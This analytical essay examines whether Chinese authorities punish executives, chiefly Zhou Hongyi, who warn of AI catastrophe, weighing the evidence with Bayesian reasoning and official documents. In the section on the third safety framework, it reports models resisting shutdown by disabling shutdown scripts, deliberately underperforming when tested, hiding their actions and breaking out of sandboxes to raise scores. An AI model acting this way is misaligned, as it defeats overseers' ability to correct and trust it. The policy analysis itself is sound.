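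The interview followed a month of argument over an American proposal to slow AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to raise its models' capabilities more slowly, but said this did not mean an end to training, according to Zaobao's *Anthropic吁AI公司放缓开发 OpenAI与马斯克赞同* ("Anthropic urges AI companies to slow development; OpenAI and Musk agree"). Global Times attacked the plan as a Cold War script for containing China, according to World Journal's *美大佬喊「AI煞車」* ("American tech bosses call for AI brakes", 2026).

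Zhou shared much of that suspicion. He told TMTPost that the American companies were pressing the accelerator while shouting about the brakes. He thought they wanted rules so strict that latecomers could never catch up, much as the nuclear powers had promoted non-proliferation once they had bombs, and that they hoped Washington would tighten its sanctions on China. But he disagreed with Chinese commentators who dismissed AI safety as a "Star Wars 2.0", an American trick to lead China astray. He granted that they had a point but called their view one-sided. He said the American stories were exaggerated but the risk of losing control of AI was real.

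This is bolder than anything he said in 2023. He argued that the risk was real while a leading state newspaper was treating American talk of it as a pretext, but he didn't defend the proposal to slow down. It is too soon to know whether the interview will have consequences for him.

### The forecast that ran out

Zhou's forecast that a self-aware ChatGPT would threaten the human race within two to three years had not come true when that period ended in February 2026. Nobody appears to have held him to it. Within weeks, reporters were covering his views on lobsters in articles that did not mention the forecast. In July he told the public not to confuse a runaway agent with one that becomes self-aware, although he had done more than most Chinese executives to popularise the idea of self-aware machines.

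In October, Zhou told TMTPost that if AI really could improve itself and came to surpass the cleverest hackers, many of today's stories might become reality in two or three years, the same interval he had given before. His interviewer, Liu Xiangming, who has known him for almost 30 years, asked what exactly he meant by loss of control, but did not ask in that exchange how his earlier prediction had turned out.

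Zhou could fairly reply that he has learned something since 2023. He no longer thinks that AI needs consciousness to do harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence for this view than any he had for the old one. Still, if nobody reminds a forecaster of his failed predictions, he can keep predicting disaster without hurting his reputation.

### Why officials may have left him alone

Zhou's political standing is one possible reason his warnings were tolerated, since officials had little cause to mistake a CPPCC member for an opponent. But his seat would also have made him more conspicuous if they had disliked what he said, so it can't explain much by itself.

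Zhou's business probably matters more, since 360 sells defences that the state wants anyway. If an executive at a company that only makes chatbots gave the same warnings, he would be telling regulators and customers that his own product might be dangerous. This could explain why Zhou speaks when others don't, and why officials tolerate him.

Zhou has also tended to warn about American products, including ChatGPT in 2023 and Mythos and OpenAI's agents in 2026. Officials could easily take such warnings as support for building Chinese systems. That would help explain why they tolerated him, but it fits his later statements less well. OpenClaw was running on Chinese users' computers when he warned about it, and in October he said that all models, wherever they were trained, were inclined to pursue their goals by any means. If officials had tolerated him only because he pointed at America, these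 statements should have got him into trouble. The OpenClaw remarks apparently did not, but they concerned deleted files rather than catastrophe.

Zhou also enjoys publicity more than most of his peers do. In April 2024 he auctioned his used Maybach for 9.9 million yuan, according to DoNews. The following year he said that bosses who become online celebrities can use their audience to sell products, but warned that the audience can turn on them. A startling prediction is useful to someone with this approach even if it proves wrong. Some of the quieter executives may simply not want to live so publicly.

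Zhou held a political advisory seat, ran a security business, directed his warnings at American AI and liked attention, so it is impossible to tell from his treatment which of these protected him. The treatment of a chatbot maker who sold no security products and gave the same warning about his own models would be a much better test.

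## What an unpunished warning can and cannot prove

Several things may have protected Zhou, but his case still makes it unlikely that the Chinese authorities punish every public warning of AI catastrophe. We should draw any further conclusions about the state separately from those about other executives.

### Toleration and silence

How officials treat an executive who warns of catastrophe is evidence about what the state will accept, but it doesn't show why other executives are silent. They may be afraid, unworried or uninterested, so their silence doesn't show what the state will accept either. Officials might not mind such warnings at all, while executives stay quiet because they wrongly fear punishment. Officials might also be ready to punish every warning but never need to, because no executive thinks catastrophe is likely.

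If people with unwelcome opinions keep quiet and observers give little thought to who isn't speaking, the acceptable opinions can look like everyone's. In *Breaking the Spiral of Silence*, Huang designed an experiment on Berkeley students to test this idea. Someone who read only Chinese executives' optimistic statements could make the same mistake and conclude that they were all optimists.

Officials who leave a speaker alone may approve of what he said, dislike it but tolerate it, or not have paid attention. Inattention could explain why nothing happened after Zhou's forecast of February 2023, which appeared in one newspaper report among many. It is a poor explanation for why nothing happened after he repeated the forecast in March, at a forum hosted by a State Council research centre. Approval would explain why state newspapers publicised his call to keep building AI, but those newspapers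 left out his prediction of a new species. Toleration fits best for the prediction itself, since people close to the government heard it, did not promote it and took no visible action.

What the next speaker can expect depends on which reading is right. If officials approved of Zhou's warning, he can expect a welcome for saying the same thing. If they merely tolerated it, he can expect them to leave him alone. If they weren't paying attention, he still doesn't know how they will react when they are.

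### Three hypotheses and Bayes' rule

The state's limit on warnings of AI catastrophe could lie in at least three places:

- **A, a blanket limit:** the authorities punish any such warning.
- **B, a narrow limit:** they punish only warnings that fault Chinese policy or ask China to slow down.
- **C, no effective limit:** they would leave alone even an executive who asked China to stop.

Asking only whether A is true would not distinguish B from C, which are very different situations for an executive. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to weighing evidence about single cases, explain that we can't judge how well evidence supports a hypothesis until we know the alternatives. Their example is a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is his bitter ex-spouse, who could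 have planted it, but much stronger evidence if the only other suspect is a total stranger.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, the probability we give it before seeing the evidence. We multiply the prior by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Then we divide by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses, so that the new probabilities, called posteriors, add up to 1:

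P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [P(A) × P(E | A) + P(B) × P(E | B) + P(C) × P(E | C)]

Here E is the fact that Zhou went unpunished, and H is the hypothesis we are assessing. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these chances. The priors are equal so that they favour no hypothesis. Under A, he has a small chance of escaping punishment through a lapse in enforcement. Under B, he is fairly safe because he wanted China to build faster, though an official might misread him. Even under C, he has a small chance of being punished.

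| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that Zhou goes unpunished | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blanket limit | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 3% |
| B, narrow limit | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 47% |
| C, no effective limit | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 50% |

The case nearly eliminates A and leaves B and C almost equally likely. Zhou was 18 times as likely to go unpunished under B as under A, but only about 1.06 times as likely under C as under B.

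A reader who disagrees with the equal priors can substitute others, as Fairfield and Charman suggest. If he starts out 80% confident in A, 15% in B and 5% in C, then after Zhou's case he should be about 18% confident in A, 61% in B and 21% in C. He would lose most of his confidence in a blanket limit, but he would still think B about three times as likely as C.

Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers of this kind are partly arbitrary, but the numbers are still useful for showing which judgement the conclusion depends on. Here it depends on the figure of 0.05. Most reasons for caution about Zhou's case are reasons to think this figure is too low.

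### What would separate a narrow limit from none

Further warnings like Zhou's would hardly help distinguish B from C, because both hypotheses predict that the speakers go unpunished. Even ten independent cases would leave B at about 37%. Zhou's own later warnings are even weaker evidence, because they are not independent of his first. Fairfield and Charman stress that each new piece of evidence must be judged in light of what came before. Once we know that Zhou went unpunished for a warning in February, we should expect him to go unpunished for one in March, perhaps because something protects him.

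A useful case would be one in which a prominent executive asked Chinese companies to stop training more powerful models, or said that the government's AI policy was leading to catastrophe, somewhere officials were bound to notice. Suppose he had a 10% chance of going unpunished under B, and the same chances as before under A and C. If he went unpunished, the probability of C would rise from 50% to about 91%. If the authorities punished him, the probability of B would rise from 47% to about 90%.

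Punishment would be harder to interpret in practice, because the authorities don't always give their reasons. China barred Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, from the mainland in 1996, according to The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025). In China Books Review's *Life on Blacklist* (2025), Link recalls trying to work out which of his "errors" had caused the ban. If an executive called for a halt and then faced a tax investigation, outsiders could only guess whether the two were connected.

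Such a case may also never arise, because if executives believe there is a narrow limit, none of them will cross it and the authorities will have nobody to punish. Joshua Daymude, Stephanie Forrest and Robert Axelrod simulated how people choose between dissent and self-censorship when an authority can punish them. ScienceBlog reports that the simulated societies moved towards silence as surveillance and punishment intensified, even without overt coercion. So there could be a very effective limit even if no executive has been punished.

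B may also be wrong about where the limit lies. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, a study of Chinese internet posts, found that censors were no more likely to remove posts that criticised the state, even harshly, than other posts. If officials treat executives the same way, one who criticised AI policy on their own might be safer than one who organised a petition among other developers.

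### Survivors and private warnings

We may know about Zhou partly because he escaped punishment. Suppose 20 executives had warned of catastrophe and each had an independent 5% chance of escaping punishment. The chance that at least one escaped would be 64%. Anyone who studied only an executive who escaped would take his luck as evidence that such warnings were allowed.

Gerring warns in *Case Study Research* (2007) against choosing several cases with the same outcome and treating them as representative. He makes an exception for researchers trying to disprove a claim that something always happens. Levy likewise holds in *Case Studies* (2008) that one contrary case can refute such a claim, provided that measurement error is low. Zhou's case is therefore good evidence against the claim that the authorities always punish these warnings, but it doesn't show how often they do. To learn that, we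 would have to find everyone who gave such a warning and what happened to each of them.

The selection problem is probably less serious for heads of companies than for other people. People noticed when Jack Ma dropped out of public view, and 19 chief executives probably could not do the same unnoticed. An engineer's deleted post or lost job, however, could easily escape attention.

The people who speak are also self-selected. Loury argues in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that when certain opinions carry penalties, public debate comes to reflect those penalties rather than what people believe. Those who voice such opinions anyway tend to be protected from the penalties or to reject their audience's moral premises altogether. If this is true of Chinese executives, those who warn of catastrophe have the least to fear, and their treatment will make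 speaking look safer than it would be for the rest.

Officials may warn a speaker privately, so we may record him as unpunished when he was not. In *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay on ChinaFile, Link described "chats" in which police threatened overseas Chinese who were back for a visit and told them not to mention the threats. He had heard about a dozen such stories among his own friends. These stories are about overseas Chinese more than 20 years ago, so they are a poor guide to how often officials warn executives today, but they show that the state can keep a threat quiet.

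If half of all punishments were invisible, Zhou's chance of appearing unpunished under A would rise from 0.05 to about 0.53, and the posterior for A would be about 21% instead of 3%. A private warning to Zhou could explain why reports of his speeches stopped mentioning conscious machines in mid-2023, but his new product could also explain it. By 2026 he was talking openly about loss of control, so any private warning had either lapsed or never covered that subject.

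### Whether Zhou is an easy case or a hard one

A chemist can safely generalise from one water molecule because they all behave alike. Gerring points out that social scientists can seldom do this, and that any study of a single case leaves some doubt about whether the case is typical. One way to deal with this doubt comes from the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who asked in 1975 what makes a single case a demanding test of a theory.

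Gerring distinguishes most-likely cases from least-likely cases, as researchers now commonly do. In a most-likely case, everything apart from the theory points towards the outcome that the theory predicts, so the theory is seriously weakened if the outcome fails to occur. In a least-likely case, everything else points away from the outcome, so the theory gains strong support if it occurs. Gerring's example of a least-likely case is Li Settlement, a poor village in Fujian province that nonetheless had paved roads with drainage ditches. The political scientist Lily Tsai used it to support her theory that villages with strong social ties govern themselves better.

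A most-likely case for the theory that the authorities punish warnings of catastrophe would be an executive whom they had every other reason to punish. Zhou's fame and his stark forecast made punishment more likely, but his political seat, his security business and his support for Chinese AI made it less likely. He looks much closer to a least-likely case. Hertog calls the traditional grounds for such classifications "relatively hazy", and someone who thought fame was dangerous in China might classify Zhou differently.

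If Zhou is a least-likely case, his escape should weaken the theory only modestly, as Levy explains. The calculation cut A much further, to 3%, because it tested a strict version in which the authorities punish any warning from anyone, whatever the speaker's connections. In a looser version, the authorities would punish these warnings unless the speaker was well connected or useful. Zhou might then have had a 50% chance of escaping punishment, which would leave A at about 21%.

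Levy calls the reasoning behind least-likely cases the "Sinatra inference", after the song lyric about making it in New York. By this reasoning, a theory that holds where it is least likely to hold should hold anywhere. The toleration of Zhou's warning doesn't support such an inference, because he gave it in one of the settings where a warning was most likely to be tolerated.

### Limits that are unclear or that move

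People who don't know where a limit is tend to stay well inside it. After China arrested two visiting sociologists in 2001, a young professor at an American university cancelled a research trip there, although she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. Link writes that she didn't expect her topic to cause trouble, but "had no idea what behavior did cause trouble". He compares the state's power over speech to a giant anaconda coiled in a chandelier. The snake seldom moves, because the people below adjust their behaviour without being told.

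Chinese executives may be in the professor's position, saying less than they safely could. Zhou's example would help them only if they knew why he went unpunished. An executive without Zhou's political seat or security business can't tell whether the same warning would be safe for him, so he could sensibly keep quiet even after watching Zhou speak for years.

The limits can also change after someone has tested them. Link recalls that the Party encouraged qigong breathing exercises in the 1980s as a symbol of national pride. In the 1990s, after some qigong masters began building organisations outside Party control, the authorities condemned the same exercises as an "evil cult". The limits on writers have also tightened. Under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, writers could avoid censorship with "line ball" writing, named after a shot that just touches the edge of the table, but China Heritage's *Elephants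 Anacondas* describes the pressure under Xi as almost intolerable.

Zhou's treatment is therefore evidence about what executives could say in 2023. Official documents have since discussed loss of control, which may have made the subject safer to raise. But after Global Times attacked Amodei's proposal in September 2026, an executive who asked for a slowdown might have seemed to be taking Anthropic's side.

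### The objection from arbitrary enforcement

A sceptic could say that Zhou's case shows nothing, because the Chinese state punishes people arbitrarily. The two sociologists arrested in 2001, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, were accused of collecting classified "internal" documents. Link notes that many other scholars routinely collected such documents and came to no harm. Anyone who had concluded from those scholars' experience that the practice was safe would have been wrong. Vague rules also let officials act whenever it suits them, so they could ignore a speech for years and then use it against the speaker.

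An unpunished case is weak evidence of safety, as the objection holds, but it is not worthless, because even arbitrary punishment happens at some rate. Suppose we add a hypothesis D, under which the authorities punish 30% of those who warn of catastrophe, whatever they propose. Fairfield and Charman advise starting again with new priors when a new hypothesis appears, so each of the four hypotheses now starts at 25%. After Zhou's case, A falls to about 2%, while D rises slightly to 27%. The case is still strong evidence against near-certain punishment, but almost no evidence against arbitrary punishment.

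It would take many more cases to show that the risk of punishment is low. If ten executives each ran a 10% risk of losing their companies for giving a warning, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten went unpunished. Even an executive who thought catastrophe quite likely might stay silent rather than take that risk.

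## What the Chinese state says about losing control of AI, and how it answered calls to slow down

How much risk Zhou took by warning of catastrophe depends partly on what officials were saying at the time. An executive who repeats an official warning is fairly safe, but one who speaks first has to guess how officials will react. Zhou spoke early, and over the next three and a half years Chinese diplomats, a standards committee and eventually Xi Jinping all talked about AI escaping human control, though observers disagree about what they meant.

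### Official warnings from 2023 to 2026

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, addressed the Security Council on AI on 18 July 2023, five months after Zhou's forecast. He said that countries had to stop the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". He also wanted to prevent "autonomous machine killing". These remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. MIRI picked statements that make China look willing to cooperate, so the memo shows how far officials have gone but not how often they talk this way.

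In October 2023 the foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative. In the passages MIRI quotes, the ministry encourages the use of technology to prevent AI risks and supports talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. These passages are more about who should govern AI than what might go wrong.

The first AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, was far more specific. According to The Straits Times, it said it could not be ruled out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Self-aware AI was a common idea in Western writing, so it need not have come from Zhou.

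MIRI records that Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that the world would meet a "gray rhino" if "reckless competition among countries" continued. A gray rhino is an obvious danger that people ignore.

The second framework, from September 2025, kept the earlier scenario but had it begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, The Straits Times reported. That November, the state-run newspaper China Daily told its English-language readers that the framework did not rule out self-aware systems trying to break free of human control.

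Xi (2026) addressed the subject himself in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July. He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control", and he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But he gave much more of the speech to economic growth, open-source AI and help for developing countries, and he urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity".

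| Period | What officials said | What Zhou was saying |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2023 | The science ministry promised AI strong support | A self-aware ChatGPT might threaten the human race |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun: a runaway wild horse; a stop button | Organisations should keep unreliable models in a cage |
| August–September 2024 | Framework 1.0: AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | Criminals can use AI to write attack software |
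| July 2026 | Xi: governments must forestall loss of control | OpenAI's runaway agents are dangerous but not self-aware |
| September–October 2026 | Framework 3.0: AI shows signs of accelerating itself | Loss of control is certain; agents cheat to reach their goals |

Zhou doesn't seem to have taken his forecast from officials. Self-aware machines had disappeared from reports of his speeches more than a year before the first framework made them an official concern. By 2026 both he and the officials were talking about agents that break out of tests. He may have been following them by then, but the break-in at Hugging Face that July gave everyone the same example to discuss.

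### The third framework

All three frameworks are guidance rather than law. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that the government issued the third in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, China's standards administration, also shows the most alarm in one respect. It lists things that models have reportedly done already, whereas the earlier versions described what future AI might do.

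According to the committee, some models kept working on their tasks after users told them to shut down, altering or disabling the shutdown script to do so. Others detected tests and deliberately performed worse or hid their actions. Models had also broken out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The committee attributes these cases to industry reports and does not claim to have verified them. It warns that such behaviour could let AI evade human intervention.

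In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, with models improving themselves recursively, so that each improvement helps produce the next. It says people should be vigilant about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control, and calls for research into agreed rules for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI. A Chinese executive who uses that phrase can now cite an official document.

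The committee does not recommend slowing down, however. Its framework calls innovation and development the "first priority" in the same sentence that mentions catastrophic risks. The committee instead recommends monitoring, warning systems, emergency response and "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can try out new technology and make mistakes. Most of these measures would create work for security companies. Shares in several Chinese cybersecurity firms had been rising for days and rose again on the morning after the release, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The article doesn't attribute the rise to the framework, but an executive in Zhou's business has little to lose when officials take loss of control seriously.

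### What officials mean by losing control

Western safety researchers usually worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Their worst fear is that a very capable system will pursue some other goal and resist correction. Chinese officials may mean something else when they talk about losing control of AI.

Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, raised this doubt about Xi's July speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. She notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks that by "loss of control" Xi probably meant AI systems misbehaving, and she believes it was the first time he had applied the phrase to AI specifically. In January he had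 given a similar warning to the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, but about future technologies in general.

Even so, Arcesati thought it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign researchers' worries about alignment. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control meant preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. People could lose control in this sense by letting AI make too many of their decisions, even if no machine disobeyed them.

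Officials also talk about control when they discuss weapons and enemies. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that humans must control AI weapons to avoid "technological runaway", according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reported American demands for unrestricted military use of AI companies' technology. That September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks and put the security of the political system first. He worried that hostile forces would use models outside Chinese control to spread harmful messages, according to Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* ("China's double fear of artificial intelligence", 2026), a Bulgarian article based on a Newsweek report. As Vesti summarises them, none of the six risks is clearly about AI escaping all human control.

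The third framework, which appeared two months after the DigiChina comments, weakens Arcesati's doubt as it applies to technical officials. The committee lists refusing to shut down and deceiving testers, both standard examples of misalignment, as "inherent" risks, along with inadequate alignment during training. Xi had also spoken of "inherent and secondary risks", which Arcesati took as a possible hint that he was thinking about flaws in the models themselves. But the committee's inherent risks also include invented answers, biased data and faulty chips, so Xi could have used the phrase without thinking about alignment.

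Regulators have given the term a more practical meaning in their rules for AI agents. In May 2026 three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The harm could be as small as a deleted folder. Brian Tse, founder of the AI safety group Concordia AI, said in the same article that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

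If Tse is right, the officials' ranking may have changed as Chinese models improved. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that decision makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. In March 2023, Zhou had given the same reason for not worrying yet. Lu thought that officials were now paying more attention because Chinese models were approaching the frontier and because a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to engage with other countries' worries. She left open whether they would act on what they said.

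So an executive who warns of loss of control can use an official phrase without committing to one meaning. This probably makes the phrase safer to use, but it also makes his warning less informative unless he describes the harm.

### The reaction to Amodei's essay in September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development, and Chinese officials then had to respond to a concrete proposal. In it he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold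 War script*, 2026).

Global Times replied the next day with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". It accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing afterwards, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). It attacked the ban on chip sales, action against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more advanced one) and tighter security against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported. The newspaper thus accepted that AI could get out of control, and used that danger as an argument against containing China.

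China Daily followed on 14 September with an editorial calling the American executives' position a "coordinated play". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial claimed the executives wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors keen on American AI. But China Daily also wrote that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed their planned talks on AI safety.

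The same day, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented his remark as a response to laboratory chiefs who had called for slower development. A reader of Xinhua's report alone could conclude that Guo saw fear of AI as the problem.

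Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* suggests otherwise. The reporter had also asked about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security, a part of the question that Xinhua left out. Global Times also translated Guo's first phrase as "spreading threat narratives", which fits a complaint about how China is portrayed better than one about warnings of runaway AI.

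Guo's answer on 15 September supports this reading. Reporters asked him about the dangers American AI experts had described. One researcher who had recently left Anthropic had said that people building advanced AI seriously believed it might kill humanity by the end of the decade. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Guo said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to "prevent it from getting out of control", and that he cited the new framework. He didn't dismiss the experts' fears, but he didn't say that extinction was likely either. This answer seems to conflict with his answer on Monday only if he meant fear of AI when he spoke of "fear-mongering".

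State media kept attacking the Americans' motives. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article republished by People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, quoted an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric about China "hostile" and "groundless". On 18 September, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) granted that there were "legitimate safety concerns" but argued that the companies were really protecting their market dominance. It pointed out that they were still buying computing power, preparing to list shares and releasing new models. Zhou made much the same point in October.

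### Whether officials object to slowing down or to the terms

These replies suggest that a Chinese executive can name the danger, since officials name it too, but shouldn't ask for a slowdown, because officials would think he was serving American interests. Guo's two answers are consistent with this, as is the priority that the third framework gives to development. The framework also lists export controls by "individual countries" among the security risks to AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. An executive who endorsed Amodei's whole essay would therefore be endorsing export controls, which an official safety document treats as a danger.

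The hostile reaction is hard to interpret because the essay combined a slowdown with measures against China. All three proposals on the Global Times list would hurt Chinese companies, and none is the slowdown itself. The newspaper's complaint about negotiating only after "strangling" China is partly about the order of events. Officials might have reacted differently to a slowdown that bound both countries equally and left chip sales alone. Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, according to The Korea Times, but he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

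The 2023 pause letter is a better comparison because it applied to all laboratories and did not single out China. The Chinese critics whom Global Times quoted at the time objected to stopping AI development rather than to American motives. Their objections support the part of the rule about slowdowns being unwelcome, but not the part about American interests.

The case of one Chinese signatory makes even the first part doubtful. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the letter and was later among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025, according to MIRI. Signing evidently had not disqualified him. But Zeng is a scientist who doesn't run an AI company, so an executive who signed might be treated differently.

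State media also saw a plot to contain China in President Donald Trump's rejection of a slowdown. Trump called worries about AI safety a "hoax" and wanted the United States to keep its lead. In Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), Chinese experts said that the apparent split between Trump and the executives reflected a single American effort to hold China back. The experts could hardly have been reacting to the request for a slowdown, since Trump opposed one, but both he and the executives were American and wanted China to stay behind. Trump claimed that restrictions on AI would benefit China, according to ETV Bharat, so anyone who asked for a slowdown that month could be accused in either capital of helping the other country.

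Beijing has also been willing to slow the release of AI products. Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the internet regulator finished its rules for generative AI, and they released several major products after the rules took effect that August, according to Channel NewsAsia. Companies could presumably keep training larger models during the delay. An executive could therefore cite it as a precedent for holding a product until regulators were ready, but not for asking competitors to stop training.

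Not all the suspicion of American motives comes from state media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post about losing his edge to AI, and it went viral. He wrote that if he sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would end his career just the same, and that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". He also said that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu mentioned the censors when explaining why he had cut short a passage on AI and communism, but he wrote openly about the race and his own distress. American engineers also make his argument against slowing down alone.

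Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University, had expressed a similar suspicion a year earlier in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), arguing that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. Dong's example was that the United States, by stressing existential danger from the most advanced models, makes its own companies look essential to controlling it. Dong added that practical safeguards were still needed however people defined the risk. China Daily first published the essay, so it was acceptable in the state press to distrust American warnings and still treat the danger as real. Zhou took the same position in October 2026.

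Official warnings also don't fully explain why executives named the danger in 2023. Zhou warned of self-aware AI before Zhang Jun spoke at the United Nations and well before the first framework, so neither could have given him political cover. The official documents better explain why an executive could talk about loss of control in 2026. Even then, they wouldn't necessarily protect someone who said that Chinese policy was causing it.

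The people whom officials and state newspapers attacked in September 2026 were all Americans, beyond the reach of Chinese censors. Their treatment shows which arguments an executive in China would face if he called for a slowdown, but not whether he would also be punished. He could reduce the risk by quoting Ding on reckless competition and asking China and the United States to slow down together, with no limits on chip sales. State newspapers would find it harder to call that a Cold War playbook, though his competitors might still ask why China should slow down while it was behind.

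## Other company executives and engineers who spoke of grave AI risk

Zhou sells security software, so his treatment is a poor guide to what would happen to an executive whose main product is an AI model, such as Zhang Peng. Zhang runs Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models also called Z.ai, and has signed two international statements that treat AI as a possible threat to human existence. The second called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms everyone at nearly all mental tasks. Several other people at Chinese companies have spoken publicly about serious risks, though most had smaller harms in mind or wanted Chinese developers to go faster.

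### Zhang Peng's two signatures

Zhang signed the first statement at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, one of a series that brings Chinese and Western scientists together. The participants agreed on "red lines" for AI. According to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, as well as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

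Three other company figures signed: Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Edward Tian, chairman of the AsiaInfo Group. The newsletter AI Safety in China called Zhang's and Li Hang's signatures notable because neither had voiced major concerns about the most advanced AI before. It added that the statement did not commit their companies to any safety measures. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classes the statement as addressed mainly to governments, so Zhang was asking them to restrain his industry.

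On the second day, scientists from the meeting presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and heads of companies. The organisers write that the discussion covered existential risks and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The organisers had good reason to describe the meeting favourably, and they don't name the officials. But if their account is right, officials knew of the statement almost immediately, so ignorance of it would not explain why there was no visible penalty.

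Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the series' next statement, in Venice that September. The statement called AI safety a "global public good." It asked states to agree on how they would respond to AI emergencies, and asked developers to give much fuller guarantees that their systems were safe.

The second statement Zhang signed went further. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably and the public strongly supported doing so. The statement's preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to loss of control and "even potential human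 extinction".

None of Zhang's best-known American counterparts signed the statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight large developers and lists Zhang as the only company leader who signed. Six employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but none were executives. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

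Signing probably did little harm to Zhang's business. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and a ban would stop the leading American companies before it stopped Zhipu. In January 2026 Tang said that China's gap with American models might still be widening, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zhang may have signed because he feared superintelligence, or because he saw little harm in a ban that would let his company catch up. But the pause proposed in 2023 would have given Chinese companies the same chance to catch up, and Zhou rejected it anyway.

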